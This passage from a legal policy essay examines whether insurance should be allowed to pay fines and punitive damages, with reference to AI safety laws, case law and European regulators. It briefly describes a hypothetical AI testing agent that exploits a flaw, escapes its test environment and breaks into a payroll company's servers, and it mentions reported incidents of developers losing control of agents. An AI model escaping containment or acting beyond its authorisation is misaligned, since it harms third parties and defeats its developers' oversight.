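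*Safeway* did not concern a company's own insurance policy, but the law firm CMS reported that the result would interest directors' insurers, whom the directors might have asked to pay. CMS also reported that the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal. If an English AI company is fined because a manager deliberately released an unsafe model, it may therefore struggle to recover the fine from the manager or the manager's insurer. The outcome is less certain if the breach was merely careless. Later, in *Patel v Mirza*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider the purpose of the law that the claimant broke, other public policies, and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate.

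France has reached a position close to Italy's without a statute. The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, announced in *Les sanctions pécuniaires prononcées par une autorité administrative ne sont pas assurables* (2025) that insurers may not pay fines imposed by any administrative authority. It relied on a constitutional principle that offenders must bear their punishments personally. The Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, restated in a 2007 opinion that this principle applies to administrative penalties as well as criminal ones. The rule applies even if the insurer and its customer didn't know about it, according to Clifford Chance's *Insurance is not a safety net for administrative sanctions* (2025). But the announcement isn't law, and the ACPR itself left the final decision to the courts. K&L Gates think cover for a negligent breach may still be arguable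 in France.

| Rule | Who it binds | What it forbids | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Private Insurance Code, article 12 | Insurers | Covering any administrative sanction | The contract is void |
| New Zealand, Health and Safety at Work Act, section 29 | Insurers, policyholders and anyone else who offers to reimburse | Covering fines and infringement fees under the Act | The policy has no effect, and offenders face a fine of up to NZ$50,000 for a person or NZ$250,000 for a company |
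| UK, Financial Conduct Authority rule | Firms the FCA regulates | Insuring against the FCA's fines | The FCA can discipline the firm |
| England, *Safeway v Twigger* | A company that owes a competition fine | Recovering the fine from its directors or staff | The court rejects the claim |
| France, ACPR statement | Insurers | Covering fines from any administrative authority | The clause is void, if the courts agree |

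California's section 533.5 is unusual beside these rules because it also stops insurers from paying for the defence.

### The European patchwork

Most European debate about insuring fines has been about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows fines of up to €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Whether a company can insure these fines depends on each country's law, and the same will be true of fines under the AI Act.

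Two surveys eight years apart show that it is hard to determine what these laws allow. Aon and DLA Piper's 2018 guide covers 30 jurisdictions. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that they found only two, Finland and Norway, where a company might be able to insure GDPR fines. They thought these fines were generally uninsurable in 20 others, including the UK, France, Italy and Spain.

Aon returned to the subject with a different law firm, A&O Shearman, in *The Insurability of cyber fines* (2026). In a change from Finland's earlier classification, A&O Shearman now list it with Portugal among the countries where fines after cyber incidents are explicitly uninsurable on grounds of public policy. The UK's classification moved the other way, at least on paper. The firm describes the law in England and Wales, Ireland and the Netherlands as uncertain because no court has tested it. German law is also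 unsettled, although K&L Gates report that most German legal scholars think such insurance is void and that the financial regulator might investigate insurers who offered it.

The 2026 report also notes that an AI company that breaks several laws in one incident could owe separate fines under the AI Act, the GDPR and EU cybersecurity rules. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50bn runs an AI system that screens job applicants, and poor security lets criminals steal the applicants' data. In principle, the developer could owe up to 4% of turnover under the GDPR and 3% under the AI Act, a total of €3.5bn. The AI Act's 7% ceiling applies to practices the Act prohibits, as Aon (2026) says, although A&O Shearman's announcement applies it to security failures in high-risk AI systems.

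Aon found that insurers cover the cost of lawyers, investigations, notifying people and repairing systems more consistently than they cover fines. Companies generally can't insure against non-monetary sanctions, such as an order to suspend operations or a ban on a manager, so regulators can use these sanctions to deter companies even where fines are insurable. An order to withdraw a model might worry an AI developer more than a fine would.

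### Objections to a ban

Insurers raise premiums after a claim, but the company will usually still pay only part of the fine. Suppose a company owes a €100m fine, pays a €10m deductible, and then faces premiums that are €5m a year higher for five years. It would pay €35m in total. If the insurer raised premiums enough to recover the whole fine, the policy would be little more than a loan, and the company would have less reason to buy it.

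This reply is incomplete, because a company also pays for insurance before anything goes wrong, and a risk-based premium charges a careless company more every year. Wisdom's complaint that other customers would pay also depends on whether the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. Suppose ten AI developers each face a possible $1bn penalty. Nine are careful and have a 1% chance of incurring it each year, while the tenth has a 5% chance. Expected penalties come to $140m a year, so an insurer that can't distinguish among the ten must charge each about $14m. The careless developer then pays $36m less than its expected penalties, and the nine careful ones make up the difference by paying $4m extra each. An insurer that could distinguish would avoid this subsidy by charging the careless developer $50m and the others $10m each.

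Without a ban, regulators could still deter insured companies by raising fines above the limits of their policies, because the companies would pay the excess themselves. But regulators can't exceed the maximum fine that a statute sets, which in California's SB 53 is $1m per violation. They would also need to know what insurance each company has, and a fine large enough to hurt an insured company could destroy an uninsured one that did the same thing.

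Below the limit, a higher fine may achieve nothing. The developer in the earlier example faced a possible $1bn penalty and, once fully insured at a flat premium of $50m, had no reason to buy a $20m safeguard. Doubling the penalty to $2bn doubles the premium to $100m, but the developer pays that with or without the safeguard, so it still doesn't buy it. If the premium varies with care, doubling the penalty raises the saving from buying the safeguard from $40m to $80m a year. Higher fines therefore help only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is, and in that case insurance was already doing little damage.

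Another objection is that corporate fines already fall on people who did nothing wrong. When a company is fined $1bn, its shareholders lose the money, and most of them had no say in the decision that led to the fine. If innocent people will pay either way, it is hard to see why they must be the shareholders and not the insurer's customers.

Supporters of a ban can answer that shareholders are better placed to bear a penalty than an insurer's other customers. Shareholders profited from what the company saved by cutting corners, and they can sell their shares or vote against the directors. Executives paid partly in shares also lose money when the company is penalized. This argument is weaker when a company's founders control most of the votes, because outside investors can do little except sell.

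*Safeway* further complicates the objection. The court made the company bear its own fine, which protected the individuals the company blamed for it. CMS called the ruling good news for senior managers. So the rule that an offender must bear its own punishment can leave the people who made the offending decision with less to fear, unless regulators punish them directly. A&O Shearman notes that newer EU cybersecurity rules make senior managers personally liable and allow regulators to bar them from management.

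In *McNulty*, Judge Gewin doubted that a ban would deter at all. He saw little chance that losing insurance would stop drunk drivers if the threat of criminal punishment hadn't. He expected the opposite result, since insurers had helped teach the public about dangerous driving and would have less reason to do so if they left the market. He also thought the line between wanton and merely negligent conduct was often too fine for a whole policy to depend on, and would have denied cover only for wilful, malicious or fraudulent conduct.

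A drunk driver is a poor guide to how an AI developer will behave. Smith probably never thought about his insurance before he got into the car. A large company has lawyers and accountants who can compare the cost of a safeguard with the cost of a fine, so a rule about who pays the fine is more likely to change its behavior. But supervision by an insurer may also work better on a company, because an insurer can inspect a company's testing procedures but can't ride along with a driver. Neither Wisdom nor Gewin had data on whether insurance made people more reckless, and Gewin said that there was "no certain measuring stick" for the law's effect.

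A ban can be unfair to the policyholder as well. Smith reasonably assumed that his policy covered him, and his insurer let him go to trial believing it. The Fifth Circuit was "shocked" but still would not make the insurer pay, because an insurer's silence can't create cover that public policy forbids. The court left Smith and McNulty free to sue the insurer for failing to warn him. New Zealand handles this better by making it an offence to offer the cover.

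### A ban for AI penalties

On this argument, legislators should expressly ban insurance for AI safety penalties but still allow it for compensation. The frontier AI laws of California and New York have no rule on insurance, so developers and insurers must guess what a judge would decide. A few lines in each statute would settle the question. Section 29 of New Zealand's Act is the best model because it binds everyone who might pay. If a ban covered only insurers, an AI developer could ask its parent company, a large investor or its cloud provider to promise to pay its fines.

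A legislature would also have to decide whether to ban cover for carelessness. New Zealand and Italy do, while *McNulty* would not stop an insurer from paying for simple negligence. Under SB 53, such a ban would apply to a developer that sent an incident report to the wrong address and missed the deadline. That would do little harm, because the maximum penalty is $1m and the company earns more than $500m a year. Under the AI Act, a negligent breach can cost 3% of turnover, so such a ban would expose companies to very large losses for mistakes.

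The sanction for breaking the ban would also need thought, because a maximum of NZ$250,000 would do little to deter an insurer or developer dealing with a €1.5bn fine. The rule that the policy has no effect probably matters more, because a developer gains little from a promise of cover that it can't enforce in court.

A ban like this would still let developers insure what they owe to victims. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's records, the developer's insurer could compensate the hospital and pay the developer's lawyers. New Zealand and the FCA both allow cover for legal defence. Supporters of a ban have little reason to copy California's restrictions on such cover, because their argument is about punishment, and a company defending itself may have done nothing wrong.

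Some payments are hard to classify as either penalties or compensation. New Zealand's division is simple because a fine goes to the court and reparation goes to the victim. But a judge in a nuisance case might order an AI company to pay into a fund that helps hospitals and schools secure their computers against the company's agents. The money would repair damage and prevent more of it, though most recipients would have suffered no loss. A statute that banned cover for "penalties" and allowed it for "compensation" would leave the courts to decide which this was.

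## The case for allowing insurance

Most US states let insurers pay punitive damages in at least some circumstances. Courts in those states generally doubt that a ban would deter anyone, and they are reluctant to release an insurer from a promise it was paid to make. Their reasoning is strongest for a company that broke an unclear rule by mistake, which makes it useful to AI developers. It is weaker for civil penalties, the main kind of penalty in the new AI safety laws.

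### How many states allow it

In *Fairfield Insurance Company v. Stephens Martin Paving, LP* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court counted 45 states whose legislature or highest court had addressed in some way whether punitive damages can be insured. In 25 of them, public policy generally did not prohibit such insurance. Eight had a broad ban, and seven allowed cover only for vicarious liability. The other five had addressed the issue only for uninsured motorist policies, which pay drivers for injuries that an uninsured driver causes.

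Later surveys reach different totals. PropertyCasualty360's *Legal Status of Punitive Damages Insurability* (2016) lists 32 states where punitive damages are insurable and 17 where they are not. *Punitive Damages Review* (2018), a guide by the law firm Wilson Elser, lists 26 where they are insurable and 17 where they are not, including Indiana, which it marks "probably no".

| Survey | Generally insurable | Generally uninsurable | Only for vicarious liability, or "depends" | Other |
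|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Supreme Court, 2008 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| PropertyCasualty360, 2016 | 32 | 17 | None listed | 1 |
| Wilson Elser, 2018 | 26 | 17 | 2 | 5 |

The surveys differ partly because they rely on different kinds of legal authority. The Texas judges looked only at statutes and rulings by a state's highest court, so they treated Missouri as undecided. PropertyCasualty360 lists Missouri as allowing coverage, citing a 1968 appeals court decision, while Wilson Elser lists it as prohibiting coverage. Both later surveys list most of the seven vicarious liability states as prohibiting coverage.

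Some states are hard to classify. Wilson Elser marks Washington "not applicable" because the state doesn't award punitive damages. But Washington's Supreme Court has allowed insurance for them, and a Washington company can owe them under another state's law. In a North Dakota fraud case, the judges made an insurer pay a punitive award and then let it try to recover the money from its policyholder. Wilson Elser calls North Dakota undetermined, while the other two surveys count it as allowing cover. The newsletter Coverage Opinions reports that one court could find no Indiana decision on punitive damages for gross negligence.

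Even the figure of 25 is debatable. It includes Hawaii and Montana, where a policy covers punitive damages only if it expressly includes them, but leaves out Tennessee, whose Supreme Court decided the leading case in favour of cover. It also includes Virginia, whose public policy Judge Wisdom relied on in *McNulty*. A Virginia statute now permits cover for punitive damages for "willful and wanton negligence", though not for intentional acts.

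The position most states take also helps AI companies less than it seems to, because California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, are all among the eight that the Texas judges listed as having a broad ban.

### Holding insurers to their promises

The leading case, *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters Ins. Co.* (1964), has nearly the same facts as *McNulty*. A drunk driver in Tennessee injured a child, Frances Lazenby, who won $4,000.79 from him, including $1,087 in punitive damages. His insurer paid the compensatory damages but refused to pay the punitive damages. The Tennessee Supreme Court ordered it to pay those too.

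They agreed with Wisdom that punitive damages exist mainly to punish and deter. But Crutchfield's policy covered "all sums" he became legally obligated to pay as damages, and they thought an ordinary policyholder would expect this to include any claim for harm he hadn't inflicted on purpose. A court should void part of a contract on public policy grounds only in a clear case, and they didn't think this was one. Justice White, who agreed with the result, added that insurers who didn't want to cover punitive damages could easily exclude them.

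*Punitive damages* (Pope, 1995) describes an Arizona case that arose from a drag race. The court presumed that the insurer had set its premiums to reflect what it promised to cover, so making it pay would not add to the burden on other drivers. That partly answers Wisdom's complaint that the public ends up paying. A federal court in Alaska thought that voiding the cover would give the insurer a "windfall".

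Insurers themselves often ask courts to forbid payment of punitive damages. Tom Baker, a law professor, found this odd, since insurers usually complain about judges who rewrite their policies. In *Reconsidering Insurance for Punitive Damages*, Baker (1998) suggests that the arrangement suits them. The sales department can sell the broadest cover available, and the claims department can later say that the law prevents it from paying. Even if the industry does better by selling the cover, each insurer saves money by refusing a particular claim.

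In *Whalen v. On-Deck, Inc.* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court relied on freedom of contract in holding that public policy does not bar insurance for punitive damages. On-Deck made weighted rings that players slide onto a baseball bat for practice swings. One came off a softball bat, which is narrower, and hit Clyde Whalen in the face. He alleged that the company knew of this danger and hadn't warned anyone. A jury awarded him about $154,000 in compensation and $60,000 in punitive damages, but a lower court ruled that public policy barred On-Deck's insurer from paying the punitive part. The state's high court reversed that ruling because it saw no sign that Delaware's legislators wanted such a ban and would not infer one. It also thought that an insured wrongdoer could still suffer through higher premiums or the loss of its insurance.

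AI developers may often be in On-Deck's position, because people use their models in ways that the developers know about but didn't intend. If a developer knew that people relied on its general-purpose chatbot for drug doses and didn't warn them, Delaware's public policy would not stop its insurer from paying any punitive damages that its insurance covered.

Texas's Justice Hecht doubted that higher premiums were much of a punishment. In his separate opinion in *Fairfield*, summarised in Faust's *Public Policy and Coverage for Exemplary Damages* (2008), he argued that the wrongdoer would bear only a small part of the penalty and, like Wisdom, that innocent policyholders would bear the rest. The argument from freedom of contract also has no obvious limit. According to the law firm Morris James, a later Delaware court relied on *Whalen* in holding that public policy doesn't prevent insurers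 from covering fraud by a company's directors and officers. On that reasoning, insurance might cover an executive who lied about a model's safety.

The argument that a ban lets insurers break their promise to pay is strongest when judges impose the ban after the policyholder has paid its premium. It is weak against a statute that forbids insurers to sell the cover, as New Zealand's does for workplace safety fines. The Delaware judges were willing to defer to legislators. If a legislature banned cover for AI penalties, a developer that bought a policy afterwards could not claim that its insurer had misled it.

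### Awards that a company can't foresee

The Montana Supreme Court gave a different reason in *First Bank (N.A.)-Billings v. Transamerica Insurance Co* (1984). First Bank faced three lawsuits for wrongfully repossessing property. Its insurer, Transamerica, paid for the defence but said that public policy barred it from paying any punitive damages. The court disagreed. It called Wisdom's reasoning intellectually appealing but thought that reasoning did not account for how juries actually award punitive damages.

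In Montana a jury could award punitive damages against someone who had reason to know of a high risk and recklessly went ahead. The judges admitted that a defendant might not learn until after the trial that its conduct was bad enough. They had recently reinstated a punitive award for conduct that was not grounds for a lawsuit at the time. The bank's policy also covered libel, false arrest and wrongful repossession, which may cause little financial loss but lead to large punitive awards. If the insurer could pay only the compensation, the policy might be almost worthless.

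Justice White made the related point in *Lazenby* that one jury may award punitive damages where another, on the same facts, awards only compensation. Suppose a developer releases a model after one tester reports a fault that colleagues think is minor, and the fault costs a hospital $20m. The developer has a $10m deductible and $100m of cover above it. One jury finds the developer careless and awards $20m, while another finds it reckless and awards a further $80m in punitive damages.

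| | Careless: $20m | Reckless: $20m plus $80m |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays if punitive damages are insurable | $10m | $10m |
| Developer pays if they are not | $10m | $90m |

A ban therefore costs this developer $80m because of which jury heard its case. But any legal threshold produces cases like this, and nobody cites possible disagreement between juries as a reason to insure criminal fines. White's point is stronger for recklessness, which is a matter of degree, than for fraud or malice.

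The Montana judges left the details to insurers, which they thought could evaluate these risks better than a court. Some insurers would exclude punitive damages and others would cover them for a higher premium, and the results might define the limits of cover better than a judge could. The judges' ruling would last only until the law of punitive damages became more predictable or legislators decided otherwise. Montana's legislators have since made punitive damages uninsured unless a policy expressly covers them, so companies can still buy the cover.

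### Does a ban achieve anything?

The *Lazenby* judges shared Judge Gewin's doubt that a ban would deter drunk drivers when criminal laws hadn't. The Arizona judges added that there was no evidence that bans had made roads appreciably safer. Neither court had data of its own, and both were considering drivers, whose behavior is a poor guide to that of a large AI company.

Baker also favours allowing insurance, but he declines to use this argument. He thinks that if punitive damages don't deter anyone, courts should deal with that problem directly. By the same reasoning, if a fine has no effect on an uninsured AI developer, that is a reason to change the fine. Hans Linde, an Oregon judge whom the Montana court quoted, took a narrower view. He thought courts could justify a ban on insurance where it would destroy the deterrent effect, but shouldn't assume it always would.

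A Texas appeals court has responded to the complaint that insurance makes innocent people pay. The case concerned punitive awards against the makers of a football helmet and a scaffold. The court accepted that insurance shifts the punishment to other policyholders, but thought that a large uninsured company would pass the cost to its customers, who are innocent too. This is less certain for a company with competitors. If a regulator fines one AI developer $1bn and its rivals nothing, the developer may lose subscribers by raising its prices, and its shareholders will bear much of the fine.

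### Baker and Priest

Baker mainly argues that insurers already do much of what a ban is supposed to do, because they lose money when policyholders are reckless. They refuse some customers and charge others more. Drivers with a drunk-driving conviction often can't get an ordinary policy and must accept coverage limits as low as $25,000. Insurers also add exclusions once a product attracts many lawsuits, as they did with breast implants. If a developer's chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves, its next policy might exclude such claims.

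Most importantly, standard policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. Insurers have a commercial reason to do this, because people who plan to cause harm would be the keenest to buy insurance for it, a problem called adverse selection. The exclusion also goes further than a ban on insuring punitive damages, because it removes cover for compensation too. If the second jury in the example had found that the developer meant to damage the hospital, the developer would have to pay the whole $100m under the exclusion, compared with $90m under a ban alone.

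Insurance may even produce more punishment, because victims are more likely to sue when they know that someone can pay, and each award is a public condemnation of what the defendant did. Baker concludes that whether punitive damages are insurable makes little practical difference.

He admits that his case is weaker if the aim is retribution, because insurers want to avoid claims but gain nothing by making a wrongdoer suffer. He also notes that policy limits do little to restrain large companies, some of which have hundreds of millions of dollars of cover. He examined only car insurance and the parts of general liability policies that cover injury and property damage, and he warns that insurers might not control the problem as well in other types of policy, such as those for professional errors. Insurance for regulatory fines often comes in cyber policies, which he did not examine.

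George Priest, an economist of insurance law at Yale, takes the opposite side. In 2010 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, began a project on liability insurance led by Baker and another professor, Kyle Logue. Their draft would have made an insurer that wrongly refused to settle a case pay any punitive damages that followed. In *A Principled Approach Toward Insurance Law*, which the American Insurance Association funded, Priest (2017) objected that this would raise premiums and leave fewer people able to afford insurance.

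Priest's objection starts from how insurers can reduce risk, which is by pooling many losses that happen by chance and independently of one another. If a policyholder can prevent a loss cheaply, paying an insurer to estimate it, hold reserves for it and process the claim is a waste. Priest thinks punitive damages mostly punish wilful, malicious or heinous acts, which policyholders control and which don't happen by chance, so ordinary policyholders wouldn't want to pay for other people's punitive damages. He adds that most policies exclude punitive damages anyway.

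Baker's article contradicts the last claim. He reports that the standard car and general liability policies had no such exclusion, and that the industry had rejected proposals to add one because it would make the policies harder to sell. IRMI has described the belief that the standard general liability policy never pays punitive damages as "a matter of faith". The articles may disagree partly because they look at different policies. Baker suspected that exclusions were more common in the extra layers of cover that large companies buy on top of their main policy. The market may also have changed in the two decades between the articles.

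Priest and Baker largely agree on deliberate harm, since Baker's argument depends on insurers refusing to cover it. They differ over recklessness, which Priest's description doesn't fit well. In many states a company can owe punitive damages without intending any harm. For a board overseeing thousands of employees, whether one team ignores a warning this year is partly a matter of chance. Priest could answer that boards can reduce recklessness by hiring better managers, but they can reduce ordinary carelessness the same way, and everyone agrees that carelessness is insurable.

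His argument also works better against compulsory cover than for a ban. If nobody wants to buy insurance for punitive damages, a ban is unnecessary. If some companies do want it and an insurer will sell it at a price that reflects the risk, he hasn't shown what is wrong with the sale. He observes that many states want offenders to bear their own costs, but this repeats the argument about punishment.

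The pooling problem Priest raises is more serious for AI. Only a handful of companies meet the legal definition of a large frontier developer, and they use similar methods, so a newly discovered flaw might expose several of them to penalties in the same year. An insurer can offset this by insuring unrelated risks such as ships and warehouses. But with data from only a few companies, it can't estimate the chance of a penalty as reliably as it can estimate the chance of a car crash with data from millions of drivers.

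### Little support in Europe

European law gives supporters much less to cite. Finland and Norway once looked open to insuring data protection fines, but A&O Shearman now list Finland as barring such cover. Supporters can still cite Norway, based on an eight-year-old survey, and a few countries, such as England and the Netherlands, where no court has settled the question.

### New and unclear duties for AI developers

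Safety duties for AI developers are new, and courts have interpreted few of them, so an honest developer can break one without realising it. Suppose a company with a turnover of €200m makes its companion chatbot warmer and more encouraging. Most users like the change, but some lonely ones become dependent on the chatbot and stop seeing their doctors. The company thinks it has improved its product, but a regulator might decide that the chatbot manipulates people in a way likely to cause serious harm, which the EU's AI Act prohibits. The maximum fine would be €35m, more than a sixth of the company's turnover.

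This is close to the Montana judges' worry about defendants who learn only after the trial that their conduct deserved punishment. A fine can't deter a mistake that the company couldn't have recognised. It may instead lead the company to avoid anything the rule might cover, including useful products. Insurance would reduce that pressure, since the company could launch the chatbot knowing that an honest misreading of the rule wouldn't ruin it.

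Some new duties also put careful companies at greater risk of penalties. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. A developer that promises weekly tests and outside reviews can break its framework in more ways than one that promises to "consider" them. The $1m cap makes this a small worry for now, but larger penalties would give developers a reason to promise less. Insurance would reduce the financial risk of promising more.

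Supporters also argue that insurance helps smaller companies to compete. Priest points out that a few hundred dollars a year buys an American driver $300,000 of liability cover, whereas few families could save that much in case of an accident. Similarly, the small AI provider in the earlier example could owe half its €30m turnover under the AI Act. If the chance of such a fine were 2% a year, the average annual cost would be €300,000, and an insurer might charge €450,000. Without insurance, the company would have to set aside €15m or accept that a single fine could close it. A developer with a turnover of €50bn could pay its maximum fine from its own funds.

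Opponents answer that a legislature could clarify vague rules or require a warning before the first fine. They add that rules become clearer as regulators publish guidance and courts decide cases, so vagueness might justify allowing insurance for a few years and then reconsidering, much as the Montana judges limited their ruling. They also argue that the same uncertainty makes the cover hard to price, so insurers may not offer it to the start-ups that need it most.

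The argument about small companies doesn't apply to the American frontier laws, which penalize only developers with more than $500m in revenue. Not every case involves confusion about the rules, either. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI publicly disclosed only some of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. If a court found that the company had hidden the others on purpose, unclear drafting would be a poor excuse.

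### Which arguments apply to civil penalties

American courts developed these arguments for punitive damages, and some of them don't transfer well to civil penalties. The argument about premiums applies if an insurer has expressly promised to pay fines, as QBE has for fines under AI laws. But the usual cyber policy pays fines only where that is legal, so the insurer has made no firm promise to pay them. *Lazenby* relied on the word "damages", and an ordinary policyholder is less likely to think that a fine owed to the state counts as damages.

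The argument from uncertainty also applies to civil penalties, though for different reasons. Civil penalties are in some ways more predictable than punitive damages, because a statute sets a maximum and a developer can ask a regulator, but not a jury, what a rule means. However, the number of violations can be hard to predict, and a regulator may not have to prove recklessness, since negligence is enough for some fines under the AI Act. An honest mistake is therefore more likely to lead to a civil penalty than to punitive damages.

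Baker's arguments apply least well to AI safety penalties. Insurers normally exclude intended harm, but a developer that deliberately fails to file a safety report may not intend to harm anyone, so insurers would need a new exclusion for deliberate rule-breaking. The argument that insurance encourages victims to sue is also irrelevant, because an attorney general doesn't need the prospect of a payout to sue.

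Victims have more at stake in whether punitive damages are insurable than in whether civil penalties are, because civil penalties go to the treasury. In the *Fairfield* case, Roy Bennett, who worked for a highway paving company, died when a machine rolled over. His family received workers' compensation benefits, and Texas law then let them sue his employer only for punitive damages. The court held that public policy didn't bar the employer's insurer from paying those damages. Without insurance, the family could have collected only what the employer itself could afford.

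The law is also less favourable. Pope found that states barring cover for punitive damages generally bar it for civil penalties as well. If that is still true, it counts against insurance for penalties under the frontier AI laws, because all three states with such laws restrict cover for punitive damages. States that allow cover for punitive damages may still bar it for civil penalties, because a court might let an insurer compensate a victim but not pay a fine.

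Some payments are hard to classify as either damages or penalties. CorVel, a company that arranged discounts on medical fees, owed damages under a Louisiana statute because it hadn't given the notices the law required. Its insurance policy excluded "penalties", but the Delaware Supreme Court decided that the exclusion didn't apply to these damages, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules That Statutory Damages Are Not Excluded "Penalties"* (2015). If an AI law let each affected user claim a fixed sum from a developer, the developer could cite that ruling to argue that its insurer should pay, even under a policy that excluded penalties.

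## Rules that depend on fault and on the share covered

Many courts let an insurer pay a penalty when a company is liable for someone else's wrong, but not when the company itself behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. A legislature could also let insurers pay part of a penalty and leave the rest with the company. Rules based on fault are hard to apply to an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment, because the agent is not a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong.

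### Answering for an employee

Illinois appeals courts have followed the usual rule that insurance can cover punitive damages owed for someone else's conduct but not for the policyholder's own. In *Scott v. Instant Parking* (1969), the court made an insurer pay punitive damages that a company owed for its employee's conduct. In *Beaver v. Country Mutual* (1981), another appeals court refused to make an insurer pay punitive damages that a drunk driver owed for his own conduct, but it left the earlier ruling in place. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurability of Punitive Damages* (2013), which describes both cases, finds that courts tend to be more lenient when the policyholder is answering for someone else.

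Cases are harder when the employer was also somewhat at fault. In *U.S. Concrete Pipe Co. v. Bould* (Supreme Court of Florida, 1983), a company's driver had caused an accident that killed two people. The victims' side argued that the company knew the driver was overtired and had kept him on despite a history of accidents. A jury awarded $800,000 in punitive damages. Under Florida law at the time, an employer owed punitive damages for an employee's wanton conduct only if it had "some fault" of its own. The company's insurer, Hartford, argued that any such fault took the company outside the exception for vicarious liability.

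The court disagreed by four votes to three and ordered Hartford to pay. It reasoned that a merely careless employer was still liable for its driver's misconduct, and that the award would be uninsurable only if the employer's own conduct had been wanton. Justice Ehrlich agreed, because he thought few businesses could survive if one poor decision about an employee might lead to a huge uninsured award. He also admitted that Hartford's payment did not punish U.S. Concrete.

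The dissenters started from that admission. Chief Justice Alderman wanted to abolish vicarious liability for punitive damages, so that a company would owe them only for its own wanton conduct. Justice McDonald would have made U.S. Concrete pay the award itself because, at 6.2% of its net worth, it would hurt the company without bankrupting it.

English law is at least as generous. In *Lancashire County Council v Municipal Mutual Insurance Ltd* (1996), the insurer argued that a policy paying "compensation" for wrongful arrest and similar wrongs excluded exemplary damages. The Court of Appeal thought most people would take the word to mean any damages owed to a victim. It also held that public bodies may lawfully insure against vicarious liability for exemplary damages, even where the conduct was criminal. Kansas rejects the exception altogether. Its Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that a title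 company could not insure punitive damages for a corporate officer's recklessness, because the state's ban applied no matter who had misbehaved.

### The Texas approach

In *Fairfield*, the case about the paving worker's death, the Texas Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the policy's wording covers punitive damages and, if so, whether public policy forbids that coverage. If legislators have decided the matter, judges follow them. Texas doctors, for example, can't buy malpractice insurance that covers punitive damages. If legislators haven't decided, judges weigh the freedom to make contracts against the purpose of the punishment.

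The paving company's policy was lawful because Texas's insurance department had approved a standard form that covered gross negligence but not intentional harm. Gross negligence there means knowing of an extreme risk and going ahead anyway, which is close to what other states call recklessness. So the court let an insurer pay for a company's own recklessness, at least in workplace injury cases, which Florida would not have allowed.

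The judges declined to announce a rule for other kinds of policy, but they said insurance may be proper if one employee does wrong and managers know nothing about it, because a ban would "penalize many for the wrongful act of one". "Extreme and avoidable conduct" might call for a different answer.

A federal appeals court faced such a case four months later. An employee at a group home run by Res-Care poured bleach on a resident. Other staff failed to treat her burns, which covered more than 40% of her body, and she died. Res-Care's insurer settled with her estate for $9m and then sued Res-Care for the part it considered punitive. According to *Fifth Circuit Allocates Between Covered and Uncovered Amounts* (2008), the trial judge put that part at $5m, and the appeals court agreed that Res-Care had to repay it. Although one employee poured the bleach, the court treated the case as extreme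 because the home had documented, systemic problems of care.

An AI developer with a long internal record of escaped agents could be in a similar position, and would struggle to blame a single engineer. The law firm Thompson Coe concluded from the two cases that Texas companies can be certain of the answer for only one type of policy, and that for other types it depends on the facts.

### Leaving part of the cost with the company

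Laws and policies differ on how serious a fault must be before it is uninsurable. Illinois and Florida don't let a company insure against its own recklessness. The policy in *Fairfield* excluded only intentional harm, and California's section 533 is similar. AI developers seldom want their models to hurt anyone, so an insurer can pay for nearly every accident if only deliberate breaches are uninsurable. If reckless breaches are uninsurable too, cover depends on what the company's staff knew and how they responded.

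Another design lets the insurer pay for lawyers but not for the penalty, as the New Zealand and FCA bans do. A recent Illinois case ended similarly. Sampen (2026), in *Court Finds Punitive Damages Claim Created Conflict of Interest*, describes a 2012 crash involving a truck owned by Pan-Oceanic Engineering. The injured driver, Fletcher McQueen, alleged that the company knew its truck was badly loaded. A jury awarded him more than $163,000 in compensation and $1m in punitive damages. Pan-Oceanic paid the $1m, and its insurer, Grange, paid the compensation. The courts also made Grange pay the defence lawyer's full fees, although the lawyer had more than doubled his rate during the appeals.

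Cover like this can create a conflict of interest between an insurer and its customer. The Illinois judges pointed out that a company facing punitive damages of unknown size might want to settle, while an insurer that won't have to pay them might prefer to gamble on a trial. For that reason, Pan-Oceanic was entitled to choose its own lawyer at Grange's expense. With a civil penalty, the insurer could be the one that prefers to settle, because an insurer that pays only for lawyers saves money if the company gives in early, even on bad terms.

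A legislature could instead allow insurance for penalties but require the company to pay a share of each one itself. Most liability policies already have a deductible, but the insurer and its customer set the amount, and a big customer may be able to bargain it down. They could not reduce a share set by law. A percentage would suit the AI Act's turnover-based fines better than a fixed sum would. If the two developers in the earlier example, with turnovers of €50bn and €1bn, had to pay a fifth of their 3% fines, they would pay €300m and €6m, or 0.6% of turnover each. The law would also have to stop a company from insuring its share under a second policy or recovering it from its parent.

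### An agent that escapes

Suppose a developer is testing how well an AI agent can find security flaws. The agent finds one in the test environment, gets onto the internet and breaks into a payroll company's servers, doing $20m of damage. Nobody at the developer told it to do this. If a human tester had done this on purpose, a court could hold the developer vicariously liable for the tester. When an AI agent does it, there is no other wrongdoer for whom the developer could be vicariously liable.

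Most legal writers therefore don't treat these systems as agents in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts for another person, as an employee does for an employer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the apparent consensus. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses the law on human agents as a list of problems to avoid, and regards AI agents as fundamentally software. English law seems to take a similar view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms. According to the law firm Freshfields, the panel reasoned that AI can't itself be liable because it has no legal personality. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the panel also thought a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human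 input.

On this view, the developer's liability is direct. A court would ask whether the company isolated the test environment properly, watched the agent while it worked, and acted on earlier escapes.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that a company should be directly liable for failing to train or supervise an AI program with due care. They also think it should be liable for what the program does on its behalf, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does. Where the law requires an intention, they think judges should presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Their examples are defamation and copyright, but this presumption would also affect what an insurer can pay.

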